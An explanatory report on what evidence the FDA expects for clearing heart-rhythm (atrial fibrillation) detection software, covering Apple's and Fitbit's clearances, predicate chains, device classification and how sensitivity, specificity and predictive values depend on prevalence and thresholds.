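# Evidence the FDA needs to clear heart-rhythm monitoring software

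## Heart-rhythm software and what FDA clearance means

Heart-rhythm monitoring software analyzes signals from a watch, a skin patch or a phone and alerts the wearer or a doctor when the heartbeat looks irregular. Most companies design it to find atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke and often comes and goes. In the United States, a company usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, before it can sell such software. For most products that permission is a "clearance", which the FDA gives after reviewing evidence from the company. The evidence the agency expects depends partly on what the company claims for its product. For software that works from the pulse, it also depends on five requirements the FDA wrote in 2018, when it reviewed a feature of the Apple Watch.

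### Why atrial fibrillation is easy to miss

In a healthy heart, the two upper chambers, the atria, contract in step and push blood into the two lower chambers. The CDC, the US public health agency, explains that in AF the atria beat irregularly and blood flows less well into the lower chambers. Some people have brief episodes and others have AF permanently. According to the American Heart Association's *AFib Awareness* page, AF makes a stroke five times as likely, because blood can pool in the heart and form a clot. Blood-thinning drugs lower that risk, so doctors want to find AF before the first stroke.

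Confirming atrial fibrillation (AF) takes an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A physician can use a standard 12-lead recording or a single-lead trace of at least 30 seconds, according to the review *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*. The ECG must be recorded during an episode, which can be difficult. An episode may end on the way to the hospital, and a portable recorder worn for a day will miss AF if no episode occurs that day. This problem motivated the study protocol *Screening and Risk Analysis of Atrial Fibrillation After Radiotherapy for Breast Cancer*. About a third of people with AF have no symptoms, so nothing prompts them to get a recording.

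Turakhia, Guo and colleagues (2023) estimated how many AF cases in the United States are undiagnosed in *Contemporary prevalence estimates of undiagnosed and diagnosed atrial fibrillation*. They searched insurance claims covering more than 163 million people for patients who received an AF diagnosis within three months after a stroke or a similar clot. They assumed that these patients had already had AF for some time, and used the stroke rate among known AF patients to estimate the number of undiagnosed cases. If the patients had had AF for one year, 11% of 5.6 million cases were undiagnosed in late 2015. If they had had it for two years, the figure was 23% of 6.6 million. The estimate is rough because the undiagnosed share about doubles between the two assumptions. The researchers also found that 93% of the undiagnosed group qualified for blood thinners, but that share is probably lower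 among undiagnosed people in general, because they could only observe people who went on to have a stroke. Several of the researchers worked for Bristol Myers Squibb or Pfizer, which sell a blood thinner for AF.

A device that someone wears for months has a better chance of catching an episode of atrial fibrillation (AF). *Wearable Arrhythmia Detection* (Beermann and Duncker, 2026) describes EQUAL, a randomized trial in which older people at elevated risk of stroke either wore a smartwatch for six months or received standard care. Doctors found new AF in 9.6% of the smartwatch group and 2.3% of the standard-care group. Researchers have not yet established whether finding more AF this way also prevents strokes.

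### From light sensor to notification

Software can detect AF from an ECG or from the pulse. Apple sells both kinds on the same watch and describes them in a technical paper (Apple, 2020). For an ECG, the wearer opens an app and holds a finger of the opposite hand against the watch's crown for 30 seconds. The crown and the back of the watch each have an electrode, so the finger and the wrist close a circuit. The watch records a trace similar to one lead of a clinical ECG. In AF, that trace lacks the small regular wave that normally comes before each beat, and the gaps between beats vary. An algorithm labels the trace as normal ("sinus") rhythm, AF, high or low heart rate, or inconclusive.

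The app can misclassify other irregular rhythms or fail to classify them. When Apple tested the second version on people with frequent premature beats from the lower chambers, the algorithm gave no classification for 48.8% of recordings and labeled 24.1% of the rest as AF. The wearer also has to start each recording, which someone without symptoms has little reason to do.

Pulse-based software runs in the background and uses photoplethysmography (PPG), which senses the pulse optically through the skin. The FDA describes the steps in its decision summary for Apple's pulse feature, which the medical-device software consultancy Innolitics reproduces in full in *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature*. Green lights on the back of the watch shine into the wrist, and light-sensitive diodes measure how much light comes back. Each heartbeat sends a pressure wave through the arteries and briefly increases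 the volume of blood under the sensor, which changes the reading. If the wearer keeps still, the watch can pick out individual pulses and measure the time between them.

A one-minute series of these beat-to-beat intervals is a tachogram. A person with a steady pulse of 60 beats a minute produces about 60 intervals, all close to one second, with some drift as the person breathes. In AF the intervals vary irregularly. If the watch captures too few pulses in the minute, it discards the measurement without showing it to the user. (The FDA blacked out the minimum in the summary it released.) Otherwise the algorithm labels the tachogram "irregular" or "not AF".

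An irregular tachogram starts what Apple calls a confirmation cycle, in which the watch takes further tachograms as often as it can, but at least 15 minutes apart. The user gets a notification if 5 out of 6 sequential tachograms, including the one that started the cycle, are irregular within 48 hours. If two are classified as "not AF" before then, the watch returns to its slower schedule and no longer counts the irregular readings it has already collected.

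Requiring repeated irregular readings reduces false notifications from stray errors. Suppose the algorithm wrongly labels one tachogram in ten as irregular in a person with a normal rhythm, and that each error is independent. After a false reading starts a cycle, a notification follows if the next four readings are all wrong (probability 0.1⁴), or if one of those four is right and the fifth is wrong (probability 4 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴). The combined probability is about 1 in 2,200. Real errors are less independent, because someone with frequent premature beats may produce irregular tachograms all day, and repetition does much less to screen those out.

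The rule also makes short episodes harder to detect. Five readings at least 15 minutes apart take about an hour, so a single half-hour episode cannot trigger a notification. The watch may also take no readings during an episode. In 2018 it attempted a tachogram every two to four hours; a 2025 American College of Cardiology guide for clinicians gives the interval as two hours. At one reading every two hours, the watch examines 12 minutes of a 24-hour day, or less if the wearer moves around. Apple's labeling warns users that the feature is not a continuous monitor and that people with AF may never get a notification. Other software analyzes the pulse much more often, in some cases to estimate the share of time a person spends in AF.

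### Device classes and the routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into about 1,700 generic types and assigns each type to one of three classes, mainly by risk (FDA, *Classify Your Medical Device*). Devices in all three classes must meet "general controls", which include registering with the agency, reporting injuries and following good manufacturing practice (FDA, *Regulatory Controls*). Class I devices, such as manual toothbrushes, need to meet only these controls. Class II devices, such as clinical mercury thermometers, must also meet special controls, which are requirements that the regulation for a device type sets for every device of that type. Class III covers the devices with the greatest risk, including many that sustain life, and a company needs full premarket approval to sell one.

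Most class II devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. According to the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* page, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technological characteristics or different ones that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the characteristics differ, the company must also submit data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The agency usually decides within 90 days. If it agrees, it sends the company a letter that "clears" the device for sale. Clearance therefore means the FDA found the software as safe and effective as an earlier product with the same intended use, which is a narrower finding than approval of a class III device.

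A device cannot be cleared through a 510(k) if there is no predicate, meaning an existing device to compare it with. Federal law automatically puts a new type of device into class III, however low its risk. If the risk does not call for class III, the company can file a De Novo request to have the device placed in a lower class. It can do so after the FDA has rejected its 510(k) for lack of a predicate, or file directly if it concludes that no predicate exists. The company must show that general controls, with or without special controls, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, a successful request creates a new regulation for the device type, and the device can then serve as a predicate for later 510(k)s.

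### The 2018 decision on Apple's feature

The FDA received Apple's De Novo request for the pulse software, which Apple calls the Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature, on August 9, 2018, and granted it on September 11. The review took 33 days, against a legal limit of 120. Some of the discussion had probably taken place before the filing. *Apple Sets the Stage for FDA Regulation* (Mulero, 2018) quotes the heads of the agency and its device center as saying that the FDA worked closely with Apple while the company developed and tested its software. On September 11 the FDA also granted a separate request for Apple's ECG app, which created a related device type for over-the-counter ECG software.

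In its letter to Apple, the FDA (2018) placed the feature in class II and named the new type "photoplethysmograph analysis software for over-the-counter use". The definition covers software that analyzes PPG data and provides information for identifying irregular heart rhythms, but it excludes diagnosis. The agency declined to exempt the type from premarket notification, so every later maker of such software must file a 510(k) before selling it. The FDA's *Classification of the Photoplethysmograph Analysis Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022) added the rule to the Code of Federal Regulations as 21 CFR 870.2790, although the classification had applied since the date of the letter. As of July 2026, eCFR's *Title 21*, the government's online edition of the code, still listed it alongside the ECG regulation, 21 CFR 870.2345.

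Other devices have followed under the same regulation number. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database shows three later findings of substantial equivalence for Apple alone. The type now extends beyond AF, since the FDA's *Product Classification* database also lists software that detects a loss of pulse under 870.2790, with its own product code.

### Four risks and five special controls

The FDA based the regulation on four risks to health, which it named in its letter and matched with the kinds of evidence or information that would reduce each one. Clinical performance testing means checking the software's results in people, typically against an ECG worn at the same time. Non-clinical testing covers laboratory and engineering tests. In human factors testing, ordinary people use the product while observers check whether they handle it correctly and understand its messages. Software verification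 shows that the code meets its specification, validation shows that the finished product serves its purpose, and hazard analysis identifies how a fault could harm someone. Labeling includes the instructions for use and the explanations on the screen.

| Risk | Possible harm | Measures the FDA set against it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor incoming PPG signal | The software fails to detect an irregular rhythm | Clinical performance testing; human factors testing; labeling |
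| Misinterpretation of the output, or over-reliance on it | The user ignores acute symptoms, or stops or changes treatment for a chronic heart condition | Human factors testing; labeling |
| False negative | The software misses an irregular rhythm, which delays evaluation or treatment | Clinical performance testing; software verification, validation and hazard analysis; non-clinical testing; labeling |
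| False positive | The user undergoes unnecessary medical procedures | Clinical performance testing; software verification, validation and hazard analysis; non-clinical testing; labeling |

Labeling is the only measure listed for all four risks. Misinterpretation is the only risk for which the FDA relied on no performance data, since a user can misread a correct result as easily as a wrong one. The agency's decision summary, as reproduced by Innolitics, gives the example of a user who ignores heart attack symptoms because of the device's output. Better AF detection would not help that user, because the software does not detect heart attacks.

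From these measures the FDA derived the five special controls. In plain words:

1. The maker must test the detection algorithm clinically, under the conditions in which people will use it, and show how it performs.
2. The maker must verify and validate the software, analyze its hazards, and document its technical specifications, including the algorithm and its inputs and outputs.
3. Non-clinical tests must show that the device can recognize when the PPG signal is good enough to use.
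4. Tests with users must show that people can operate the device correctly from the labeling alone, interpret its output correctly, and know when to seek medical care.
5. The labeling must state which hardware and operating system the software needs, when it may perform worse than expected, how it did in clinical testing, what it measures and reports, and how to interpret the results.

The table and the list do not match exactly. The third control requires non-clinical proof of signal quality, but the table does not list non-clinical testing against poor signal. A company that planned its tests from the table alone could overlook this requirement, and only the controls are binding.

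The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity (the share of AF that the software detects) or specificity (the share of other rhythms that it does not flag as AF). Under the first control, a maker must demonstrate "the performance characteristics of the detection algorithm", and the FDA judges whether they are good enough for the claim. The agency can weigh a disappointing result against the rest of the submission. It granted Apple's request even though the main clinical result missed the target that Apple had set in advance.

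Companies that came after Apple have a more concrete standard to meet. A 510(k) applicant has to show that its software is as safe and effective as a particular predicate, so the predicate's results become the practical benchmark even though the regulation contains no number. Many of those results are public. The FDA has published summaries of its De Novo decisions since 2010 and describes them as a resource for makers who want to use one of those devices as a predicate and need to know what information to supply.

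## Wording the intended use and choosing the predicate

When a company writes its product's intended use, usually before it has tested anything, it also decides which predicate's results it has to match. It has to settle whether it is selling a medical device, who will use the product, which signal the software reads and whether the users have already been diagnosed with atrial fibrillation (AF). The answers determine which regulation applies, which predicates are possible and much of the evidence the FDA will need.

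### Medical device or wellness product

A watch can measure the gaps between heartbeats without being a medical device. Fitness trackers use those gaps to calculate heart rate variability, which wearers follow as a sign of stress or recovery. AF software starts from the same gaps. The FDA distinguishes the two mainly by the company's intended use, and it changed the boundary between them in 2026.

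In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells a fitness wearable, over a feature that estimated the wearer's daily blood pressure. WHOOP had not sought clearance. It argued that the feature encouraged a healthy lifestyle and did not diagnose anything. The FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension", according to the law firm Mintz's *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry that Wellness Claims Only Go So Far* (2025). On that reasoning, WHOOP could not have made the feature a wellness product by describing it differently.

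Six months later, on January 6, 2026, the FDA relaxed its position by revising its guidance on general wellness products, which are low-risk products for healthy living that it does not regulate as devices. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* that the agency did so without asking for public comment. An optical sensor that estimates blood pressure, blood oxygen or heart rate variability can now count as a wellness product if the output is "solely for wellness uses". One of the FDA's examples is a wrist-worn product that reports sleep quality, pulse rate and blood pressure to help people judge their activity and recovery. It qualifies if its blood pressure values are validated and the company doesn't refer to any disease. The FDA closed the WHOOP case in June 2026. Its closeout letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (FDA, 2026), cited the new guidance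 and the changes WHOOP had made to the product and its labeling.

Software that looks for AF is still a device. The new policy excludes products intended for "screening, diagnosis, monitoring, alerting, or management of a disease or condition", and an AF notification is an alert about a disease. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reads the guidance as allowing a wellness product to suggest that the user see a professional, but only if the message names no disease or diagnostic threshold. Telling users that their pulse was "irregular" without mentioning AF would probably not make the software a wellness product, because the FDA's definition of consumer PPG software covers information for identifying "irregular heart rhythms" and does not mention AF either.

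The FDA can also change its wellness policy more easily than a regulation. It issued final versions in 2016, 2019 and 2026, so a company that relies on the current version may have to file for clearance under the next one.

### Consumer or prescription, pulse or ECG

Once a company knows its software is a medical device, it looks for the device type that fits. Every type has a regulation number and a three-character product code. The characters do not stand for anything (FDA, Federal Register, 2026), but companies can search by code for possible predicates.

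| What the software does | Regulation | Product code | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the pulse and notifies consumers who have no AF diagnosis | 21 CFR 870.2790 | QDB | Fitbit Irregular Rhythm Notifications |
| Reads the pulse and estimates AF burden for consumers who have a diagnosis | 21 CFR 870.2790 | QDB | Apple's Atrial Fibrillation History Feature |
| Records and classifies an ECG for consumers | 21 CFR 870.2345 | QDA | Apple's ECG app |
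| Analyzes ECGs for clinicians, by prescription | Varies with the code | Usually DPS or MHX | Cardiologs' Holter Platform |
| Flags one heart condition, other than an arrhythmia, for clinicians | 21 CFR 870.2380 | QXO | Viz HCM |

The first two rows have the same regulation and code, so the device type is the same whether or not users already have a diagnosis. An existing diagnosis does change the indications for use (the cleared statement of what the device does, for whom and under what conditions) and the choice of predicate.

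Prescription software has a longer history and far more products than consumer software. Innolitics' *Cardiology AI* counts 97 cleared devices that apply AI in cardiology, 48 of which analyze ECGs. One is AliveCor's Corvair Monza, which gives clinicians a first reading of a standard 12-lead ECG. A trained person checks the output of prescription software. Consumer software has no such check, so a company selling it must show that ordinary people can use it without help. Fitbit also tested whether consumers could tell if its app was meant for them, using 33 people that included some it was not meant for.

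The choice between pulse (PPG) and ECG affects which results a company must report. The consumer ECG regulation, which Innolitics reproduces with Apple's ECG file, requires companies to report sensitivity and either specificity or positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct. They must also test the algorithm on recordings labeled by experts. The PPG regulation does not specify a measure, so a company with pulse-based software has more freedom to choose one that suits its claim.

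All of these products still need a 510(k). In February 2026 the FDA proposed in the Federal Register to lift the requirement for 24 other product codes, including those for blood pressure cuffs and sharps containers. None of the codes in the table above is on that list. Electronic stethoscopes are on it, but only those with no algorithm and no diagnostic output. The FDA names arrhythmias as an example of such an output. In deciding which devices to exempt, the FDA considers, among other factors, whether users would notice a harmful change in the device before it hurt anyone. A wearer cannot see that a company has altered a detection threshold. Comments on the proposal closed on April 7, 2026, and the FDA can still change the list, so a company should check the final version.

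### Reading an indications statement

The FDA cleared Fitbit's notification software in April 2022. The software's intended use statement is about 200 words long, and Innolitics reproduces it in full. Most of its sentences limit the claim, and each limit reduced what Fitbit had to prove.

Fitbit's software identifies rhythms "suggestive of" atrial fibrillation (AF), so Fitbit did not have to show that a notification could replace a doctor's ECG reading. The intended-use statement rules out that use. A notification can only "supplement the decision for AFib screening", alongside the user's risk factors.

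The most important word in the intended use statement is "opportunistically". The software is meant to "opportunistically surface a notification of possible AFib when sufficient data are available". The statement adds that the software will not notify the user of every episode and that the absence of a notification does not mean the user is healthy. A company that accepts these limits does not have to prove that its software catches any given share of episodes. It still has to show that its notifications are usually right, because a wrong one can lead to unnecessary medical procedures. Fitbit tested this in a clinical study by giving ECG patches to users whose pulse data had shown signs of AF and reporting the PPV of the detections that followed.

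Fitbit had to show that its software accepts good data and rejects bad data. Because it captures data only when the user is still, Fitbit did not have to show that the software could read a pulse during a run.

The intended use statement excludes people under 22 because US device law counts them as pediatric patients, according to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM*. A company that wants a lower age limit needs data to support it. Viz.ai, for example, used data from patients aged 18 to 21 to support an age limit of 18 for its Viz HCM software.

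The other excluded group is people who already know they have AF. They would learn little from a notification, and it could be dangerous if they took the absence of one as a sign that they could stop treatment. Excluding them means the company need not study those decisions. It also makes the clinical study harder, because AF is much rarer among people without a diagnosis and the company must screen many users to find enough cases.

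Fitbit took on extra testing because its statement covers "compatible consumer wrist-worn products", whereas Apple's 2018 statement covers only the Apple Watch. Fitbit listed five models, including the Sense and the Charge 4, and repeated its bench tests of signal quality on each.

These limits describe a product that checks the pulse from time to time. In comparing its product with Apple's, Fitbit wrote that neither product continuously monitors for signs of AF. Fitbit's software analyzed periods of stillness or sleep and showed at most one notification in 24 hours. A customer who wears a watch day and night could easily assume that it is always checking, especially because such products are commonly called "heart-rhythm monitors."

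A company that wants to claim continuous monitoring cannot simply reuse this wording. It would have to show how much of the day yields a usable signal and how many episodes the software finds, including short ones. The FDA might also decide that continuous monitoring is a new intended use, in which case these products could not serve as predicates.

### Fitbit's comparison with Apple

Fitbit chose Apple's original 2018 feature as its predicate and had little trouble showing that the intended use was the same. It used the same sentence to describe each product's intended use, and its indications follow Apple's almost word for word. Both products are for adults without a diagnosis, read the pulse at the wrist, and are sold without a prescription.

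The technical differences were modest. Apple's software labels each tachogram irregular or not AF, while Fitbit's has a third category for readings it cannot analyze. The products also collect readings on different schedules and hardware. Fitbit argued that these differences raised no new kind of question, because for either product a reviewer would ask whether the signal is good enough, whether a notification means AF, and whether the user understands it. Fitbit answered those questions with its own bench tests, user tests and clinical study, and the FDA agreed that the products were substantially equivalent.

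PPV describes only the people the software flagged, so Fitbit's main result doesn't show whether its software misses more AF than Apple's. The "opportunistic" wording largely excuses this omission because neither company promised to find every case, but anyone comparing the two watches as screening tools would still want that information.

### Apple's comparison with its own product

In the second case, the new product differed even more from its predicate. In June 2022 the FDA cleared Apple's Atrial Fibrillation History Feature, known as AFib History, with Apple's own notification feature, then in its second version, as the predicate. Innolitics' *Atrial Fibrillation History Feature* shows that the two products have nearly opposite indications. The notification feature is for people who have never been diagnosed with AF, while AFib History is only for people who have. AFib History sends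 no notifications and instead reports AF burden, the percentage of monitored time spent in AF, for the past week.

Apple nevertheless described the two as identical in intended use. In the intended-use row of its comparison table, it copied the FDA's definition of the device type into both columns: software that analyzes PPG data and "provides information for identifying irregular heart rhythms" without giving a diagnosis. The differences in population and output appear one row down, under indications for use. A company can therefore change whom a product is for and what it reports and still keep its predicate, provided the general purpose is the same and the changes raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness. The definition of this device type is broad enough to allow many such changes.

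The best argument for calling these the same intended use comes from the FDA's 2018 decision, which listed among the harms of the original feature that a user might stop or change treatment for a chronic heart condition. A misleading burden estimate could lead people with AF to do the same, so the risk was familiar even though the new users are more exposed to it. The argument against is that people may rely on a percentage differently. Someone who sees a weekly figure fall may conclude that the condition is improving and act on that, whereas a notification prompts a single visit to a doctor.

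The technical side was simpler, because both products use the same algorithm to classify tachograms. Apple lowered its operating point, the threshold for labeling a reading as AF, which catches more AF but also produces more false readings. On Apple's development data, sensitivity rose from 79.6% to 97% and specificity fell from 99.9% to 99.0%. Healthy people should rarely get a false alarm, but the new users are already known to have AF. For them, a few false readings shift the estimate only slightly, while missing a fifth of the AF readings would make it far too low.

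Apple could not use the algorithm's record to show that the weekly percentage was accurate, so it ran a separate study of 413 people with AF. Participants wore a watch and an ECG patch together for up to 13 days, and Apple compared the two estimates of burden. The predicate had never reported a burden, so although Apple could use it to seek clearance for the new output, it provided no accuracy result for comparison.

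### Long chains of predicates

AFib History relied on the second version of the notification feature, which Apple had tested against the first. Such chains can grow much longer. Hodson (2026), in *FDA Clears ECG Arrhythmia Analysis Library*, covers the clearance of ECG analysis software from Monebo, which has developed such software since 2002. According to the announcement, 51 later clearances trace their predicates back to Monebo's earlier products, though that count doesn't show how many steps separate the latest from the first.

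Small losses in performance can add up over a long chain of predicates. Apple's second version had to be "non-inferior" to the first, meaning not worse by more than an agreed margin. Suppose the margin on sensitivity were three percentage points and each new version lost that much. After five new versions, the software could be 15 points less sensitive than the original, although every comparison had succeeded. The starting point may also be weak, since Apple's original feature missed its main clinical target. The regulation sets no minimum that would stop the decline.

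A predicate is only part of the evidence. Each new product in this device type must meet the same special controls, including clinical testing of its own algorithm. Apple tested both versions of its notification feature on the same sensor data and reported a sensitivity of 88.6% and a specificity of 99.3% for the second. Because these figures are measured against each person's true rhythm, a reviewer can see how well the software performs as well as how it compares with its predecessor. Fitbit and Apple both collected new data for their 2022 products, using ECG patches as the reference. A steady decline in performance from one product to the next would be visible in the public summaries.

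This answers the objection fairly well for consumer PPG software, where the predicate chains are short and the companies publish clinical results. But it depends on FDA reviewers noticing a decline and refusing to accept it, and it is weaker for products whose makers show only agreement with the predicate. A company can protect itself by choosing a predicate whose users and output closely match those of its own software, and by also testing that software against ECGs.

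### The 2026 classification for AI heart software

A company with AI software might expect to use "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software", a device type that the FDA added to its regulations in September 2026. *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that the final order took effect on September 11, although the classification had applied since August 2023. The device type began with Viz HCM, which analyzes 12-lead ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle.

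The definition of this device type rules out AF software, even though the name sounds suitable. The FDA limits the type to software that uses measurements from routine medical care to suggest the likelihood of a single heart condition, as a basis for further testing, and that is "not intended to identify or detect" arrhythmias. Using AI does not put a product in this type either. AFib History uses a neural network, and the FDA cleared it as PPG analysis software. The agency sorted these products by what they report and where the data come from.

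Some requirements are also stricter. The PPG regulation leaves the design of the clinical study open, but for the new type, the company must test on real-world data from at least three geographically diverse sites, none of which supplied training data. It must also justify its performance goals in light of the risks of follow-up testing and report results for each site, each relevant demographic group and each type of recording equipment.

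The level of performance the FDA accepts depends on the claim, as the results for Viz HCM show. Viz.ai tested the software on 3,196 ECGs, and cardiologists decided from medical charts and available images who had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. The software found 68.4% of the cases, with a specificity of 99.1%. Because only about two people in 1,000 have the disease, the estimated positive predictive value was 13.7%, so roughly six of every seven flags would be wrong. The FDA accepted this because the disease is hard to diagnose and a false flag leads only to routine follow-up tests. It also restricted the software to prescription use, so flags go to a clinician rather than directly to the patient.

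Software that finds AF in a hospital ECG therefore belongs with the older prescription codes. A company that wanted to flag both AF and thickened heart muscle from one recording would probably have to meet the requirements of two device types. The FDA may keep dividing the field this way, since its product database already has a separate entry for software that flags possible aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the aortic valve.

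## Choosing what to measure

The regulation for pulse-based software does not specify a measure of accuracy, so the company chooses one. The same software can look excellent or mediocre depending on whether the company counts single readings, notifications, people or hours.

### Four units of accuracy

| Unit | What counts as one result | Usual measures | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tachogram | One reading of about a minute | Sensitivity, specificity | The algorithm classifies single readings correctly |
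| Notification | One alert to a user | PPV | A user who gets an alert probably has AF |
| Person | One wearer over the whole study | Sensitivity, specificity, PPV, negative predictive value | The software finds people with AF and leaves other people alone |
| AF burden | One person's percentage, usually for a week | Average error, limits of agreement | The percentage on the screen is close to the true one |

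A good result in one unit of analysis does not establish a claim in another. For example, Innolitics reports that Fitbit's positive predictive value was 98.2% among 225 people who had a detection while wearing an ECG patch. That result supports only a claim about notifications.

Sensitivity and specificity can also move in opposite directions when results are scored by person instead of by segment of signal. Most of the 59 studies in a 2023 review by Ding, Xiao and colleagues, *Photoplethysmography based atrial fibrillation detection*, scored short segments. One exception, by Nonoguchi and colleagues, tested a wrist-worn pulse monitor on 286 people. Sensitivity rose from 86.9% when scored by 30-minute interval to 98.0% when scored by person, while specificity fell from 98.8% to 90.6%. Each person contributes many intervals, so the software has many chances to detect AF in someone who has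 it and to wrongly flag someone who doesn't.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values

The basic measures all come from comparing the device's results with a reference ECG. Innolitics' *IRNF App* (2021) gives the counts of people for the second version of Apple's notification feature:

| | AF on the ECG patch | No AF on the ECG patch |
|---|---|---|
| Notified | 124 (true positives) | 2 (false positives) |
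| Not notified | 16 (false negatives) | 290 (true negatives) |

Four ratios follow from the table:

- Sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) = 124 ÷ 140 = 88.6%
- Specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives) = 290 ÷ 292 = 99.3%
- PPV = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) = 124 ÷ 126 = 98.4%
- Negative predictive value (NPV) = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false negatives) = 290 ÷ 306 = 94.8%

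Apple reported only sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is calculated only from people who had atrial fibrillation, and specificity only from people who did not, so neither depends on how many of each the company recruited. Predictive values do depend on that mix, because they are calculated from both groups.

Sensitivity and specificity are appropriate terms only if the comparison method is good enough to count as the truth. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the FDA asks companies that compare a test with anything less, such as an older device, to report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead. The calculations are the same, but the names differ because two devices can agree with each other and both be wrong.

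### How many wearers have AF

Apple's PPV of 98.4% would not hold for ordinary users. In the study, 140 of 432 people had AF, or 32%, and few watch owners are so likely to have it. If p is the prevalence, meaning the share of users who have AF, then:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The effect is easiest to see with 100,000 wearers and Apple's sensitivity and specificity:

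| | 2% have AF | 0.5% have AF |
|---|---|---|
| Wearers with AF | 2,000 | 500 |
| Correctly notified | 1,772 | 443 |
| Wrongly notified | 686 | 697 |
| PPV | 72% | 39% |

At the lower prevalence, the number of correct notifications falls by three quarters, but the number of false ones hardly changes because nearly everyone is free of AF in both cases. The lower prevalence is more realistic for a product that any adult can buy. Turakhia and colleagues' estimates imply that roughly 0.6 million to 1.5 million people have undiagnosed AF, or 0.2% to 0.6% of US adults.

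NPV rises as prevalence falls and reaches 99.8% when 2% of users have AF, but even software that never notified anyone would have an NPV of 98% in that group.

These PPVs are uncertain because the specificity estimate depends on only two false notifications. A 95% confidence interval for 290 out of 292 runs from about 97.5% to 99.9%, so at a prevalence of 2%, the PPV could be anywhere from a little over 40% to about 95%. A company that wants to predict its software's PPV in the general population needs to test many people without AF, because small differences in specificity change the PPV so much.

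Companies can instead measure PPV directly, but they often do so in people whom the software has already flagged. Aguilar, Macle and colleagues (2025), in *Wearable smartwatches for atrial fibrillation detection and burden estimation after ablation*, cite a PPV of 84% from the Apple Heart Study, which enrolled 419,297 people without known AF. The researchers sent ECG patches only to participants who had received a notification, and AF is much more common in that group than among all wearers. Fitbit selected patch wearers in a similar way. If 39% of patch wearers have AF, the formula gives a PPV of 99% for the next notification. PPV measured this way applies to repeat notifications, and a user's first notification is less reliable.

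Person-level figures also depend on how long people wear the device. Apple's participants wore theirs for up to 13 days. If a random 0.7% of people without AF got a false notification in each 13-day period, about 18% would have had at least one after a year. The real share is probably much lower, because the same people tend to get the false notifications, but specificity is still lower over a year than over two weeks.

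### From single readings to a notification

A notification depends on several tachograms, so a company cannot quote the accuracy of one tachogram as the accuracy of its alerts. Suppose someone is in AF all the time and the software recognizes each tachogram as irregular with probability p. If the errors are independent, meaning that one wrong reading doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong, the chance that at least five of six readings are irregular is:

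6 × p⁵ × (1 − p) + p⁶

On Apple's development data, the sensitivity for a single tachogram was 79.6% at the notification feature's setting. The formula then gives a probability of 0.391 + 0.254, or about 65%, that six readings taken during constant AF would trigger a notification. Someone with permanent AF would still get one before long, because the watch can start a new confirmation cycle after one fails, but a two-hour episode may end before the watch completes another cycle.

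The same formula gives the risk of a false notification. With a specificity of 99.9%, about one in a thousand readings of a normal rhythm is wrongly classified as irregular. Putting p = 0.001 into the formula gives a risk of about six in a quadrillion (10^15), so false notifications should practically never happen.

Apple's study shows that false irregular readings are not independent of one another. The 292 people without AF wore the watch for up to 13 days, which gives at most about 45,000 readings at one every two hours. About 45 of those should be falsely irregular, and each would start a confirmation cycle. If the errors were independent, each cycle would have about five chances in a trillion of ending in a notification. Apple recorded two false notifications, while the expected number under that assumption is about two in ten billion for the whole study.

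The errors are not independent, because premature beats and irregular rhythms other than AF can persist for hours. The clinical study of the 2018 version of Apple's feature provides evidence of this. In one part of the study, 57 people received a notification while wearing an ECG patch, and 45 of them had AF at the time. Eleven of the other 12 had a different clinically relevant arrhythmia, according to Innolitics.

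Pulse software is especially prone to this problem because a pulse signal shows when the heart beats but not the electrical activity between beats. In *Considerations on Performance Evaluation of Atrial Fibrillation Detectors*, Butkuvienė, Petrėnas and colleagues (2021) tested three kinds of ECG software on simulated recordings with increasing numbers of premature beats. A detector that used only beat timing lost accuracy quickly. So did a neural network that had the whole ECG signal, probably because it had learned to treat irregular timing as the main sign of AF. A detector that checked both beat timing and the small wave before each beat stayed largely accurate.

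A company can't calculate the reliability of its notifications from the accuracy of its tachograms. It has to count the notifications that people receive and compare them with an ECG. Its study also needs to include people with other irregular rhythms, since they receive many of the false notifications.

### Moving the threshold

The algorithm gives each tachogram a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before the software labels the reading as AF. Apple's notification feature and AFib History share an algorithm but use different thresholds. In Apple's clinical validation study, on Innolitics, the figures for single tachograms were:

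| Product | Sensitivity | Specificity | False readings per 1,000 normal ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification feature (higher threshold) | 85.5% | 99.6% | 4 |
| AFib History (lower threshold) | 92.6% | 98.8% | 12 |

The lower threshold suits a burden estimate. If the software simply reported the share of readings it labeled as AF, the expected result would be:

sensitivity × true burden + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true burden)

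For someone who spends half the week in AF, the expected estimate of time in AF is 46.9% with the lower threshold and 43.0% with the higher one. For someone with no AF, the expected estimates are 1.2% and 0.4%, respectively.

Under the independence formula, the lower threshold also looks better for notifications. At the 97% sensitivity found in development, it raises the chance of at least five irregular readings in six during constant AF from 65% to 99%, while the calculated risk of a false notification stays below one in a billion. Apple kept the higher threshold for notifications, which makes sense if false readings come in runs, because a person whose rhythm regularly causes false readings would then be much more likely to get a false alert.

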